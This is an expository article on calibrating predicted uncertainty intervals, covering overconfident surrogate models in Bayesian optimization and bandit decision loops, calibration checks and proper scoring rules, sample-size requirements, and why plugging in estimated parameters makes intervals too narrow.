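# Calibration of predicted uncertainty intervals and the effects of overconfidence in automated decision loops

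## Prediction intervals and the loops that act on them

A prediction interval is a range of values together with the probability that an outcome not yet observed will fall inside it, such as "Tomorrow's maximum temperature will be between 18 and 24 °C, with 90% probability." Weather services, central banks and engineers have long issued such forecasts for people to read, but many now go straight into software. In a decision loop, a program predicts how each available option would turn out, acts on the prediction, observes the result, updates its model and repeats. Websites choose advertisements this way, and engineers use decision loops to tune designs that are expensive to test. When the model is based on little data, its intervals are often too narrow, and the loop may then settle on a mediocre option without trying a better one.

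### Calibration and sharpness

A prediction interval comes from a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities a model assigns to the possible values of an outcome. Suppose the distribution is normal, with mean 1.40 and standard deviation 0.50. Its central 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean, from 0.58 to 2.22. The interval's nominal level is 90%, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval over many predictions of the same kind. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.50 but the model reports 0.20, the nominal 90% interval shrinks to 1.07–1.73 and covers only about 49% of outcomes. A model is overconfident when its coverage falls below the nominal level because its intervals are too narrow.

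Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so judging it requires both forecasts and outcomes. Sharpness, the narrowness of the predictive distributions, depends on the forecasts alone. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argued that forecasts should be as sharp as calibration allows, and used a simulation to show why calibration is not enough. Each day the simulation draws a mean from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows the day's mean and centers the forecast on it. A "climatological" forecaster ignores it and issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, every day. Over 10,000 days, a standard calibration check did not distinguish the two, although the ideal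 forecaster's 90% intervals are 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's are 4.7.

A climatological forecast is nearly useless to a decision loop because it gives every option the same distribution, and so no basis for choosing between them. Average coverage can also hide a fault that matters in a loop. Suppose a model's 90% intervals cover 97% of outcomes near familiar settings and 55% elsewhere. If five in six predictions concern familiar settings, overall coverage is exactly 90%. But a loop mostly compares familiar options with unfamiliar ones, and the intervals are too wide for the familiar options and too narrow for the unfamiliar ones.

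### Noise and ignorance

A wide interval can have two different causes. One is scatter in the outcomes, called aleatoric uncertainty ("relating to chance"). Two cars of the same design give slightly different measurements when crashed, and more crashes won't shrink that scatter. The other is ignorance, called epistemic uncertainty ("relating to knowledge"). If nobody has tested a similar design, a test or two would help a lot.

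In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several distinct mathematical quantities. They preferred to split a model's uncertainty into a reducible part, which new data would remove, and an irreducible part. That split still depends on the model, because a richer model can trace some of the "noise" to variables that a simpler one leaves out. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) credits this point to the older engineering literature on reliability. In the crash tests, the temperature of the steel might be one of these omitted variables.

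A decision loop needs to distinguish uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to noise, because only the first is a reason to try an option. If a design's results are uncertain only because they are noisy, trying it teaches little about its average performance.

### A search for the best setting

The loop that researchers have studied most closely searches for the best settings of a slow or expensive experiment. *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions* (Jones, Schonlau and Welch, 1998) presented the version that later work builds on. Its motivating example was a car-crash simulation that may take twenty hours to run. An engineer might want the panel dimensions that give the lowest injury score, but she cannot try every combination, because even fifty runs would take six weeks.

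She begins with about ten runs for each variable, spread evenly over the possible dimensions. She then fits a surrogate model to the results. This is a statistical model that approximates the simulation with much less computation and gives a predictive distribution for every design not yet run. A formula called the acquisition rule turns each distribution into a score. The program runs the simulation for the design with the best score, adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate and scores all the candidates again, until the budget runs out. This method is now called Bayesian optimization, and *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) still describes it as the standard framework for objectives that take a lot of computation to evaluate.

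### The Gaussian process

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the values of the unknown function at all possible inputs as normal random variables that vary together, with strong correlation between neighboring inputs and little between distant ones. A function called the kernel, $k(x,x')$, sets the covariance between the values at any two inputs. Once some results are in, ordinary rules for conditioning normal variables give a normal predictive distribution at every other input. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, write its mean and variance, for a process that starts with mean zero, as

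$$m(x) = \mathbf{k}_x^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_x^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x .$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ contains the results so far, $K$ the covariances among the tested inputs, $\mathbf{k}_x$ the covariances between those inputs and the new one, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The variance $s^2(x)$ measures uncertainty about the function's value at $x$, so an interval for a new measurement uses the variance $s^2(x) + \sigma^2$.

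With a single noise-free result $y_1$ and a starting variance of 1, the formulas reduce to a mean of $\rho y_1$ and a variance of $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the new input's correlation with the tested one. Close to the tested point, $\rho$ is near 1 and the standard deviation is near zero. Far away, the result carries no information about the new input, and the standard deviation returns to 1.

The variance formula uses the locations of the data but not the observed values. A result far from the prediction therefore shifts the mean but leaves the interval width unchanged, unless the program also revises the hyperparameters, which are the model's settings for scale, smoothness and noise. Programs usually estimate these from the same few results, and the interval width depends heavily on them. One is the length-scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. With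 the common squared-exponential kernel and a single tested point, the standard deviation one unit away from that point is 0.80 if the length-scale is 1 and 0.32 if it is 3. A length-scale three times too long here makes the interval about 2.5 times too narrow.

Rasmussen and Williams show a related effect. They generated data with a length-scale of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, then fixed the length-scale at 3 and fitted the remaining settings, which gave a noise level of 0.89. The model treated variation in the function as noise, and by the argument above, noise does not prompt a loop to explore further. This example suggests that treating estimated settings as the true ones can lead to a larger underestimation of error than Jones and colleagues thought. They knew that their formulas did this, but expected only "a slight underestimation of prediction error in small samples".

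### Rules for choosing the next trial

The simplest acquisition rule is to run the design with the best predicted mean. This rule ignores uncertainty and gets stuck in local optima. Jones and colleagues drew a function with two valleys and five tested points, where the surrogate's minimum lay almost exactly at the bottom of the shallower valley. Repeating the procedure would only have located that bottom more precisely. Gramacy (2020), in the textbook chapter *Optimization*, ran a mean-only search from 100 random starting sets on a two-dimensional test function, and the runs ended in three or four different basins.

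Expected improvement repairs this by asking how far, on average, a candidate would beat the best result so far. A candidate that turns out worse counts as zero, since the engineer still has her earlier design. With $f_{\text{best}}$ for the lowest value found and $z = (f_{\text{best}}-m)/s$, the score is

$$\mathrm{EI} = (f_{\text{best}}-m)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The score rises as the mean falls, and it rises with the standard deviation too. In the two-valley example it sends the next run to the familiar valley and the one after that across to the unexplored side.

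When lower values are better, confidence-bound rules choose the option with the lowest $m - \beta s$, an optimistic but plausible estimate of its value. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) analyzed the equivalent rule for maximization and proved limits on how much it can lose. Such proofs tend to need a stronger condition than ordinary calibration. Under the definition used in *SOMBRL* (2025), a model is well calibrated if, with high probability, the true function stays within $\beta$ standard deviations of the mean at every input and every step at once. A single miss anywhere violates this condition, whereas a 90% interval can miss one time in ten and still be calibrated in the ordinary sense.

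Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for allocating patients in clinical trials, adds randomness. For each option, the program draws a random value from the model's current distribution for that option's true quality, then chooses the option with the best draw. The program's chance of choosing an option therefore roughly matches the model's probability that the option is best. Narrower distributions make this rule, too, less likely to try options with low estimated quality.

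### A loop with two options

Suppose the best injury score so far is 1.00 and two designs are still being considered. Option A is a small variation on the current best, with predicted mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.05. Option B is unlike anything tested, with predicted mean 1.40 and standard deviation 0.50.

For A, $z$ is 1 and expected improvement is $0.05\times0.841 + 0.05\times0.242$, or about 0.054. For B, $z$ is −0.8 and expected improvement is $-0.40\times0.212 + 0.50\times0.290$, or about 0.060, so the loop tries B. B has only a 21% chance of beating 1.00, but the possible gain is large enough to justify the run.

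Now let the model be overconfident and divide both standard deviations by 2.5, leaving the means alone.

| | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement, original intervals | 0.054 | 0.060 | B |
| Expected improvement, narrowed intervals | 0.050 | 0.0017 | A |
| Mean minus two standard deviations, original | 0.85 | 0.40 | B |
| Mean minus two standard deviations, narrowed | 0.91 | 1.00 | A |
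| Thompson sampling, original | 81% | 19% | B about one time in five |
| Thompson sampling, narrowed | 98.7% | 1.3% | B about one time in eighty |

Even when overconfidence is uniform across the options, it works against the unfamiliar one, here B. B's expected improvement falls by a factor of 35 because it depended entirely on B's spread. A loses 8% of its expected improvement, most of which comes from a mean already below 1.00.

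### Why the mistake can last

Suppose the loop tries A and gets 0.95, as predicted. The target is now harder to beat, and B's score under the narrowed intervals drops from 0.0017 to about 0.0008. If A and B were the only options and measurements were exact, A's expected improvement would now be zero and the loop would try B next. But real searches usually include a great many options close to A, each with a small predicted gain. The loop may use up its budget on these, or it may have a rule to stop once no option's expected improvement exceeds, say, 0.01. Concentrating on one region before examining better ones is called premature convergence, and under some conditions it is provably permanent.

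The resulting loss is called regret, the gap between the result obtained and the best possible result. At a single step it is $f(x^*) - f(x_t)$, where $x^*$ is the best option, and the sum over all steps is the cumulative regret. If B's true value were 0.70, a system that kept using A would lose 0.25 each round, or 10 after forty rounds. Srinivas and colleagues point out that regret is never revealed to the algorithm. Computing it requires the value of the best option, which the loop is still trying to find.

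Everything that happens at A can also look right. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives a case with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so here a higher number is better. A greedy program starts with an estimate of 50% for each option and always picks the one with the highest estimate. If it happens to start with the worst option and succeeds twice, that option's estimate rises above 50% while the other two stay the same, so the program picks it again. Over time the estimate settles at 70%, which is correct, and the program keeps choosing the worst option. The estimates for the other two options are wrong, but they don't change because the program only updates the estimate for the option it chooses. In ten thousand simulated runs, the greedy program did not always end up on the best option.

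More data of the same sort may not help at all. Young (2026) proves this with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden coin flip fixes the outcome at location 1, while the outcomes at location 0 are fresh, independent coin flips. A million observations at location 0 leave the outcome at location 1 as uncertain as before, whereas one observation at location 1 reveals it. If a small share of the data comes from location 1, the uncertainty is eventually resolved, but the number of observations needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. A loop that almost never tries B is in much the same position, except that its own choices determine where the data come from.

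Most surrogates link their options, so the isolation is rarely complete. Results near A can change the estimated length-scale and with it the interval around B, and Gramacy notes that expected improvement sometimes jumps back up after a surprising result. The linkage can also do harm. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) describes how a search that concentrates evaluations around its current best can make the surrogate overconfident in the very region that guides the next choice. The paper illustrates this with a maximization problem that has two equal peaks of height 0.93, using a rule that scores options only by their probability of improvement. After ten steps, the ordinary search had found nothing better than 0.82. A second search, identical except that the model assumed ten times the noise variance and so kept wider intervals, had reached a peak.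 This single run on one curve illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

A forecast is much easier to correct when no decision loop acts on it. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) analyzes an agent that acts only once, and shows that if its predictor is calibrated, taking the action with the best predicted average is the best possible use of that predictor. Such an agent has no reason to experiment, because it has no later rounds in which to use what it learns. Errors also show up quickly when the outcome can be observed whatever anyone decides, as with the weather. Over twenty days, a forecaster whose 90% intervals really cover 49% of outcomes will miss about ten times, while a calibrated one would miss about twice. The chance of a calibrated forecaster missing ten or more times is below one in 100,000, so three weeks of records are enough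 to reveal the problem. In the loop, a record of the same length may contain only designs close to A, where the predictions came true, and no outcomes for B.

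## How calibration is measured and how much data that takes

The simplest check on a model's prediction intervals is to count how many outcomes fall inside them. Suppose there are $N$ test cases, with outcomes $y_i$ and intervals from $l_i$ to $u_i$. If $H$ of the outcomes lie within their own intervals, the observed coverage is $\hat{c}=H/N$. Coverage at one level gives no information about other levels, and it ignores the width of the intervals and the size of the misses. It can also hide bias. If all of a crash-test model's misses lie above the upper limit, the model underestimates severe injuries even if it misses exactly one time in ten.

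### Checking every level at once

Write $F_i(y)$ for the predicted probability that outcome $i$ will be $y$ or less. The inverse, $F_i^{-1}(p)$, is the predicted quantile at level $p$, the value that the outcome should stay below with probability $p$. The calibration curve gives the share of outcomes that actually do so at each level:

$$C(p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{y_i\le F_i^{-1}(p)\}.$$

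Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. For a calibrated model, $C(p)$ is close to $p$, so the curve follows the diagonal. If a model predicts the right means but a standard deviation of 0.20 when the outcomes' standard deviation is 0.50, about 25.5% of outcomes fall below its 5% quantile and 74.5% below its 95% quantile. Its curve therefore starts above the diagonal and ends below it.

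The probability integral transform (PIT) replaces each outcome by its position in its own predictive distribution, $v_i=F_i(y_i)$. An outcome at the predicted median has the value 0.5. If the model is right, an outcome has a 10% chance of landing in each tenth of its distribution, so a histogram of these values is roughly flat. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) lists the usual departures from flatness: a U shape suggests distributions that are too narrow, a hump suggests distributions that are too wide, and a triangle suggests bias. With ten bars, the overconfident model above would have about 30% of outcomes in each end bar. A model can also produce a U shape when its widths are right, if it predicts too high for half its cases and too low for the rest.

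The calibration curve is the running total of the PIT histogram, so the two contain the same information. The mean squared calibration error reduces it to one number by comparing the curve with the diagonal at $P$ chosen levels:

$$E=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\big(C(p_j)-p_j\big)^2.$$

Squaring the calibration error discards its direction. A model that reports a standard deviation of 0.20 when the true value is 0.50 has the same mean squared calibration error, about 0.021 across all levels, as a model that reports 0.50 when the true value is 0.20. In a decision loop, narrow intervals discourage exploration and wide ones encourage it, so two models with the same calibration error can lead to opposite behavior.

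### Scores that take width into account

A forecast can pass all these checks and still be useless, as the climatological forecast was. Suppose average injury scores vary across car designs with a standard deviation of 1.2, and repeated crashes of one design scatter around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5. An informed forecaster knows each design's average and reports the correct scatter. An uninformed forecaster predicts the pooled distribution of all results for every design, which has a standard deviation of 1.3. Both forecasters are calibrated, but the uninformed one's 90% intervals are 4.3 units wide, while the informed one's are only 1.6.

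Proper scoring rules detect the difference. A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome, here a penalty, so that lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use rewards instead, which only reverses the sign. A rule $S$ is proper if, when outcomes follow a distribution $Q$, no other forecast $F$ has a lower expected penalty than $Q$ itself:

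$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\,S(Q,y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\,S(F,y)\quad\text{for every }F.$$

This inequality applies to each design separately. The uninformed forecaster's distribution differs from the true distribution for every design, so it cannot score better than the informed forecast on any of them.

Pinball loss scores a predicted quantile at one level and does not measure errors at other levels. For a predicted quantile $q$ at level $\tau$, the loss is $\tau(y-q)$ if the outcome $y$ is above $q$ and $(1-\tau)(q-y)$ if it is below. At the 95% level, an outcome one unit above $q$ gives a loss of 0.95, and an outcome one unit below gives a loss of 0.05. Raising $q$ slightly reduces the loss from outcomes above it and increases the loss from those below, and the two effects balance when 5% of outcomes lie above $q$. The true 95% quantile therefore has the lowest average loss.

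For an interval with nominal level $1-\alpha$, the interval score adds a penalty for misses to the width:

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\}+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so missing by 0.3 units adds 6 to the score. This score ignores where in the interval an outcome falls. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution:

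$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. It has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast that names a single value it equals the absolute error. The logarithmic score, $-\log f(y)$ with $f$ the predictive density and $y$ the outcome, depends only on the density at the outcome. It is very sensitive to outcomes where the predictive density is close to zero.

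The table gives long-run averages for the two forecasters above and for an overconfident one who knows each design's average but reports a standard deviation of 0.2.

| | Informed | Uninformed | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90% | 90% | 49% |
| Interval width | 1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Mean squared calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Interval score | 2.1 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
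| CRPS | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.73 | 1.68 | 2.43 |

The informed forecaster does best on all three proper scores, but which forecaster does worst depends on the score. The overconfident forecaster's CRPS is only 12% above the best possible, so a good CRPS does not rule out severe overconfidence, and it makes sense to check the PIT histogram too.

Coverage and width together can also be misleading. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series in which the spread of the next value depends on the current one, and compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 forecasts. All three covered almost exactly 95% of outcomes. Intervals from the true distribution had an average width of 4.00, and a fixed interval had a width of 5.45. A rule designed to minimize average width achieved 3.79 by shrinking the interval to a single point when the next value was hardest to predict. Anyone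 looking for the narrowest intervals with correct coverage would choose that rule. The true intervals had the best interval score, 9.55, compared with 10.64 for that rule and 16.09 for the fixed interval.

An improper score can do more damage. In the same report, Gneiting and Raftery examined 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each combining five runs of a weather model. The average of the five runs had a typical error of 3.30 millibars, but the runs' typical spread was only 2.13, so the raw spread was overconfident. They then looked for the factor that, when multiplied by the spread, gave the best average score. The best factor was 1.62 under CRPS and 2.41 under the logarithmic score. They also tried two reasonable-looking but improper scores. The best factor was 0.05 when the score was the predicted density at the outcome, and 0.02 when it was the predicted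 probability of a value within one millibar of the outcome. A system that tuned its uncertainty with either improper score would shrink intervals that were already too narrow to a twentieth of their width or less.

### Average calibration and its limits

The calibration measures described so far all average over the test cases. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) distinguishes definitions of calibration by how much averaging they allow. Average calibration requires uniform PIT values over the whole population of cases. Group calibration requires them within each of several chosen groups, such as steel and aluminum designs. Individual calibration requires uniform PIT values at every input. A model can underestimate injuries for every aluminum design, overestimate them for every steel one, and still be calibrated on average.

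A forecaster that always gives the same answer for the same input is individually calibrated only if it reports the exact true distribution. Zhao and colleagues proved that no test on a finite set of independent cases can confirm this when inputs vary continuously. If a forecaster sometimes passes such a test, there is another data source on which it passes at least as often despite being badly wrong at almost every input. Each exact input occurs at most once in the data, so its single outcome cannot show whether results at that input vary. A modeler has to either assume that nearby inputs behave alike or measure the same input repeatedly.

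In practice, calibration is always approximate, even for the simplest forecast. The least informative calibrated prediction of an average would be the long-run mean, but Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* that a finite sample does not reveal that mean exactly.

Calibration in the tails should be checked separately, because a ten-bar PIT histogram puts every outcome above the predicted 90% quantile into one bar. The histogram can be flat even if 5% of outcomes exceed the 99% quantile instead of 1%. For a search, one tail may matter more than the rest of the distribution, so some benchmark studies measure calibration below a threshold such as the best score so far. In the earlier example with two options, the case for trying option B depended on the 21% of its distribution below that score.

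### What a calibrated forecast guarantees

The result from Simeone mentioned earlier, that acting on a calibrated forecast is the best use of it, requires distribution calibration, which means that among all cases that receive the same forecast, outcomes follow that forecast. Within each such group, the predicted average loss of any action therefore equals its true average loss, so the action with the lowest predicted loss is the best single action for the group. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls the two parts of this result "no surprises" (average losses are as predicted) and "no regrets" (no other use of the forecast would do better).

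The guarantee applies to averages, not to individual decisions, and it cannot make up for missing information. The uninformed forecaster satisfies distribution calibration, and an engineer who relies on its forecast does as well as anyone could with no other information. Recalibration does not remove the loss from giving the same forecast to unlike cases, which *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) calls "grouping loss".

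Average calibration is too weak for the guarantee. Suppose ten designs all have a true injury score of 1.00, and a model estimates each score with an independent normal error whose standard deviation is 0.20, which the model reports correctly. Each 90% interval has a 90% chance of containing the true score, and the PIT values are uniform. If a program then chooses the design with the lowest estimate, that estimate averages 0.69, and its interval contains the true score only 60% of the time. This is because the interval misses if any of the ten estimates is more than 1.645 standard deviations too low, and the probability that none is equals $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$. The model fails distribution calibration because designs with a forecast of 0.69 have a true score of 1.00. A decision loop always chooses by forecast, so this error can affect every step.

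Some intermediate conditions are enough for particular decisions. For example, a hospital might book a new patient if a current patient will probably leave within three days. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, proved that a decision maker can predict the average loss of every rule of this kind if and only if, for every cutoff, the forecasts are calibrated separately among the cases that lead to a booking and among those that do not. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) considers forecasts that are calibrated only for the decisions a user faces. Acting as if such a forecast were true still gives the best worst-case average result over all data sources consistent with the calibration guarantee.

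A cautious decision maker may need only an interval rather than a whole distribution. Simeone shows that if an interval has 90% coverage for a given case, and an action's result would be acceptable for every value in the interval, then the result will be acceptable at least 90% of the time. Coverage that holds only on average across cases does not guarantee this for each case.

Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker bound for models that have only average calibration. If costs are never negative and, for each action, only rise or only fall as the outcome increases, the actual cost reaches $k$ times the predicted average cost in at most a fraction $2/k$ of cases. For example, it reaches ten times the predicted cost in at most 20% of cases. Even this bound assumes that future cases come from the same population. The paper's example is a bank with a credit model that is calibrated over all potential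 customers. If the only applicants are people whose creditworthiness the model overestimates enough for them to get a loan, the bank loses money on every one of them. An automated decision loop can create the same problem even when customers don't select themselves, because it selects the options that its own model rates highly.

In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) tested how well the standard measures predict the quality of decisions. They compared forecasts for 2021 from a conventional weather model and a machine-learning one. Fifteen days ahead, the two had similar CRPS values and PIT histograms for temperature. But when the researchers simulated growers deciding whether to protect crops from frost, the machine-learning model led to costs up to 15% lower than the conventional model for crops that only severe cold damages, and up to 11% higher for more sensitive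 crops. The differences were small for wind-power bids, which depend on the whole range of wind speeds. These percentages are only rough guides, because the cost functions were hypothetical and the study checked each model against a different reconstruction of the weather. Still, the results support scoring a forecast by the cost of the decisions it leads to, when that cost is known. Raeth and Ludwig note that scoring forecasts this way turns any bounded cost function into a proper scoring rule.

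### How many test cases it takes

Observed coverage varies by chance even when the model is correct. Each outcome falls inside its interval with probability $p$, so a single hit or miss has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $N$ independent cases divides the variance by $N$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{c})=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

When true coverage is $p=0.9$ and the sample has $N=20$ cases, the standard deviation of observed coverage is $\sqrt{0.09/20}$, or 6.7 percentage points. Getting observed coverage within 2 points of the truth 95% of the time takes about 860 cases, the solution to $1.96\sqrt{0.09/N}=0.02$.

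| Independent test cases | Standard deviation of observed coverage | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | ±13 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | ±6 points |
| 860 | 1.0 point | ±2 points |
| 3,460 | 0.5 points | ±1 point |

Twenty cases are enough to detect overconfidence when 90% intervals cover only 49% of outcomes, but not when the overconfidence is milder. In 13% of twenty-case tests, a model with well-calibrated 90% intervals will show coverage of 80% or less. A model with true coverage of 80% will show coverage of 90% or more in 21% of such tests. A test with a 5% risk of rejecting a well-calibrated model and an 80% chance of detecting an overconfident one needs about 70 cases if the overconfident model's true coverage is 80%, and about 250 if it is 85%.

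Summary measures have the same problem. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the expected mean squared calibration error is not zero but the average of $p(1-p)/N$ over the levels, or about $1/(6N)$. With eight test cases it is 0.021, the same as the true error of the model whose standard deviations were 2.5 times too small. A small test can therefore make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (Foldager, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) stresses this danger for searches with few evaluations.

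Finer checks need even more data. Measuring coverage to within 2 points in each of ten groups takes about 8,600 cases in total. Checking the tails also takes many cases because misses are rare. A well-calibrated model's 99% intervals should miss about once in 100 cases, but a model that misses three times as often still has a 19% chance of missing at most once in 100 cases.

### Why data from a loop are harder to use

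A loop rarely produces enough cases. At twenty hours per run, 860 crash simulations would take about two years. The search also cannot use runs reserved for testing, and the engineer cannot train the surrogate on their results without giving them up as test cases.

The cases are usually dependent as well. If an engineer tests a surrogate on twenty similar designs, its errors will tend to go in the same direction. When the hits and misses of any two cases have correlation $\rho$, the variance of observed coverage grows to

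$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big].$$

With twenty cases and a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation rises from 6.7 to 14.7 points, about what four independent cases would give. The simple formula still holds inside a loop if the model is exactly right and each interval forecasts the very next result, because every outcome then has a 90% chance of falling inside its interval regardless of what happened before. A model with a badly estimated length-scale lacks this property, and its misses may cluster.

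Finally, the loop determines which settings are tested. Suppose again that a model's 90% intervals cover 97% of outcomes near familiar settings and 55% elsewhere. If the loop makes nineteen of its twenty evaluations near familiar settings, expected coverage is 95%, and the intervals look slightly too wide. Only one evaluation tests them in unfamiliar settings. The loop's choices also distort scores, which Gneiting and Raftery warn are directly comparable only on the same set of cases. A loop that stays where outcomes are easy to predict can have a better average CRPS than one that explores, even if both use the same model. An engineer could run extra tests at randomly chosen unfamiliar designs, but confirming 90% coverage there to within 10 points would take about 35 tests, or a month of simulation.

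## Mathematical analysis of why limited data makes intervals too narrow

A search limited to thirty or forty runs must use the same runs to estimate how the outcome depends on the settings, how fast it varies, how noisy it is and which option is best. Scarce data can make intervals too narrow at each of these steps. The simplest case is repeated measurement of one quantity, with no settings to vary.

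### Estimates treated as exact

An engineer crash-tests $n=5$ cars of the same design and wants a 95% interval for the result of a sixth test. Suppose the results follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If she knew both, the interval would be $\mu \pm 1.96\sigma$. She has only the sample mean $\bar y$ and the sample standard deviation $s$, where $s^2$ is the sum of squared deviations from $\bar y$ divided by $n-1$. A simple shortcut is to substitute $\bar y$ for $\mu$ and $s$ for $\sigma$ and report $\bar y \pm 1.96s$.

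The sixth result differs from $\bar y$ for two reasons. It scatters around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\bar y$ itself misses $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$. The estimate $s$ also varies from sample to sample, independently of both errors, and $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. It follows that

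$$T=\frac{y_{n+1}-\bar y}{s\sqrt{1+1/n}}$$

has Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. The shortcut interval contains the sixth result when $|T|$ is at most $1.96/\sqrt{1.2}$, or 1.79. With four degrees of freedom, the probability of that is 85.2%. The correct interval uses the t distribution's own cutoff, 2.776, and is $\bar y \pm 2.776\sqrt{1.2}\,s$, or $\bar y \pm 3.04s$. It is 55% wider than the shortcut.

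Many programs estimate the standard deviation by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the data most probable. For normal data, this method divides the sum of squares by $n$ instead of $n-1$. With five results, the estimate is 11% smaller than $s$, and coverage drops to 81.5%.

Most of the shortfall comes from estimating $\sigma$. If the engineer knew $\sigma$ and estimated only the mean, $\bar y \pm 1.96\sigma$ would cover 92.6% of new results. The sample variance is correct on average, but underestimating $\sigma$ lowers coverage more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The shortcut covers 63% of new results when $s$ is half of $\sigma$ and 99% when $s$ is one and a half times $\sigma$. The average of the two is 81%, well below 92.6%. The shortfall shrinks quickly with more data, and the shortcut covers about 91% with ten results, 93% with twenty and 94% with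 fifty.

The engineer can also derive the correct interval with Bayesian methods, by averaging the normal distribution over all the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that the data leave plausible. With a standard prior, whose density is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, the average is exactly the t distribution above. The shortcut gives too narrow an interval because it uses a single normal distribution, with one value for $\mu$ and one for $\sigma$, instead of this average.

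### Estimated settings in a Gaussian process

Gaussian processes have the same flaw. In geostatistics, where Gaussian process prediction goes by the name of kriging, statisticians have known about it for decades. Jones (2001), in *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces*, gives the formulas that search programs commonly use when the mean and scale are unknown:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{(\mathbf y-\mathbf 1\hat\mu)^\top R^{-1}(\mathbf y-\mathbf 1\hat\mu)}{n},\qquad s^2(x)=\hat\sigma^2\left[1-\mathbf r^\top R^{-1}\mathbf r+\frac{(1-\mathbf 1^\top R^{-1}\mathbf r)^2}{\mathbf 1^\top R^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right].$$

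Here $R$ contains the correlations among the tested inputs, $\mathbf r$ contains their correlations with the new input, $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and $\hat\mu$ is the estimated mean. The last term in the brackets accounts for the error in $\hat\mu$, but no term accounts for errors in the scale $\hat\sigma^2$ or in the correlations. The scale estimate also divides by $n$, and for a very smooth function it can shrink toward zero as evaluations accumulate, which matters for convergence proofs.

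The five crashes are a special case of these formulas. If the five tested inputs and the new input are all so far apart that their results are uncorrelated, the variance reduces to $\hat\sigma^2(1+1/5)$. The resulting 95% interval covers 84.6% of outcomes, even though the correlations are exactly right.

Usually the program must estimate the correlations too, and a few points say little about them. A single tested point says nothing at all about the length-scale. In the earlier example, the standard deviation one unit from that point was 0.80 if the length-scale was 1 and 0.32 if it was 3. Suppose the two values are equally likely and the tested result was 1.00, one standard deviation above the mean. The predicted mean one unit away is 0.61 with the shorter length-scale and 0.95 with the longer. For unknown settings $\theta$ and data $D$, the full variance of a new value is

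$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid D)=\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid\theta,D)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb E[y\mid\theta,D]\big).$$

The first part averages the variance over the plausible settings, and the second measures how much the mean varies across them. Together they give a standard deviation of 0.63. A program that plugs in a length-scale of 3 drops the second part and evaluates the first only at that favorable value, so it reports 0.32. Its 95% interval covers 54% of outcomes if the length-scale is actually 1, and 74% on average across the two cases.

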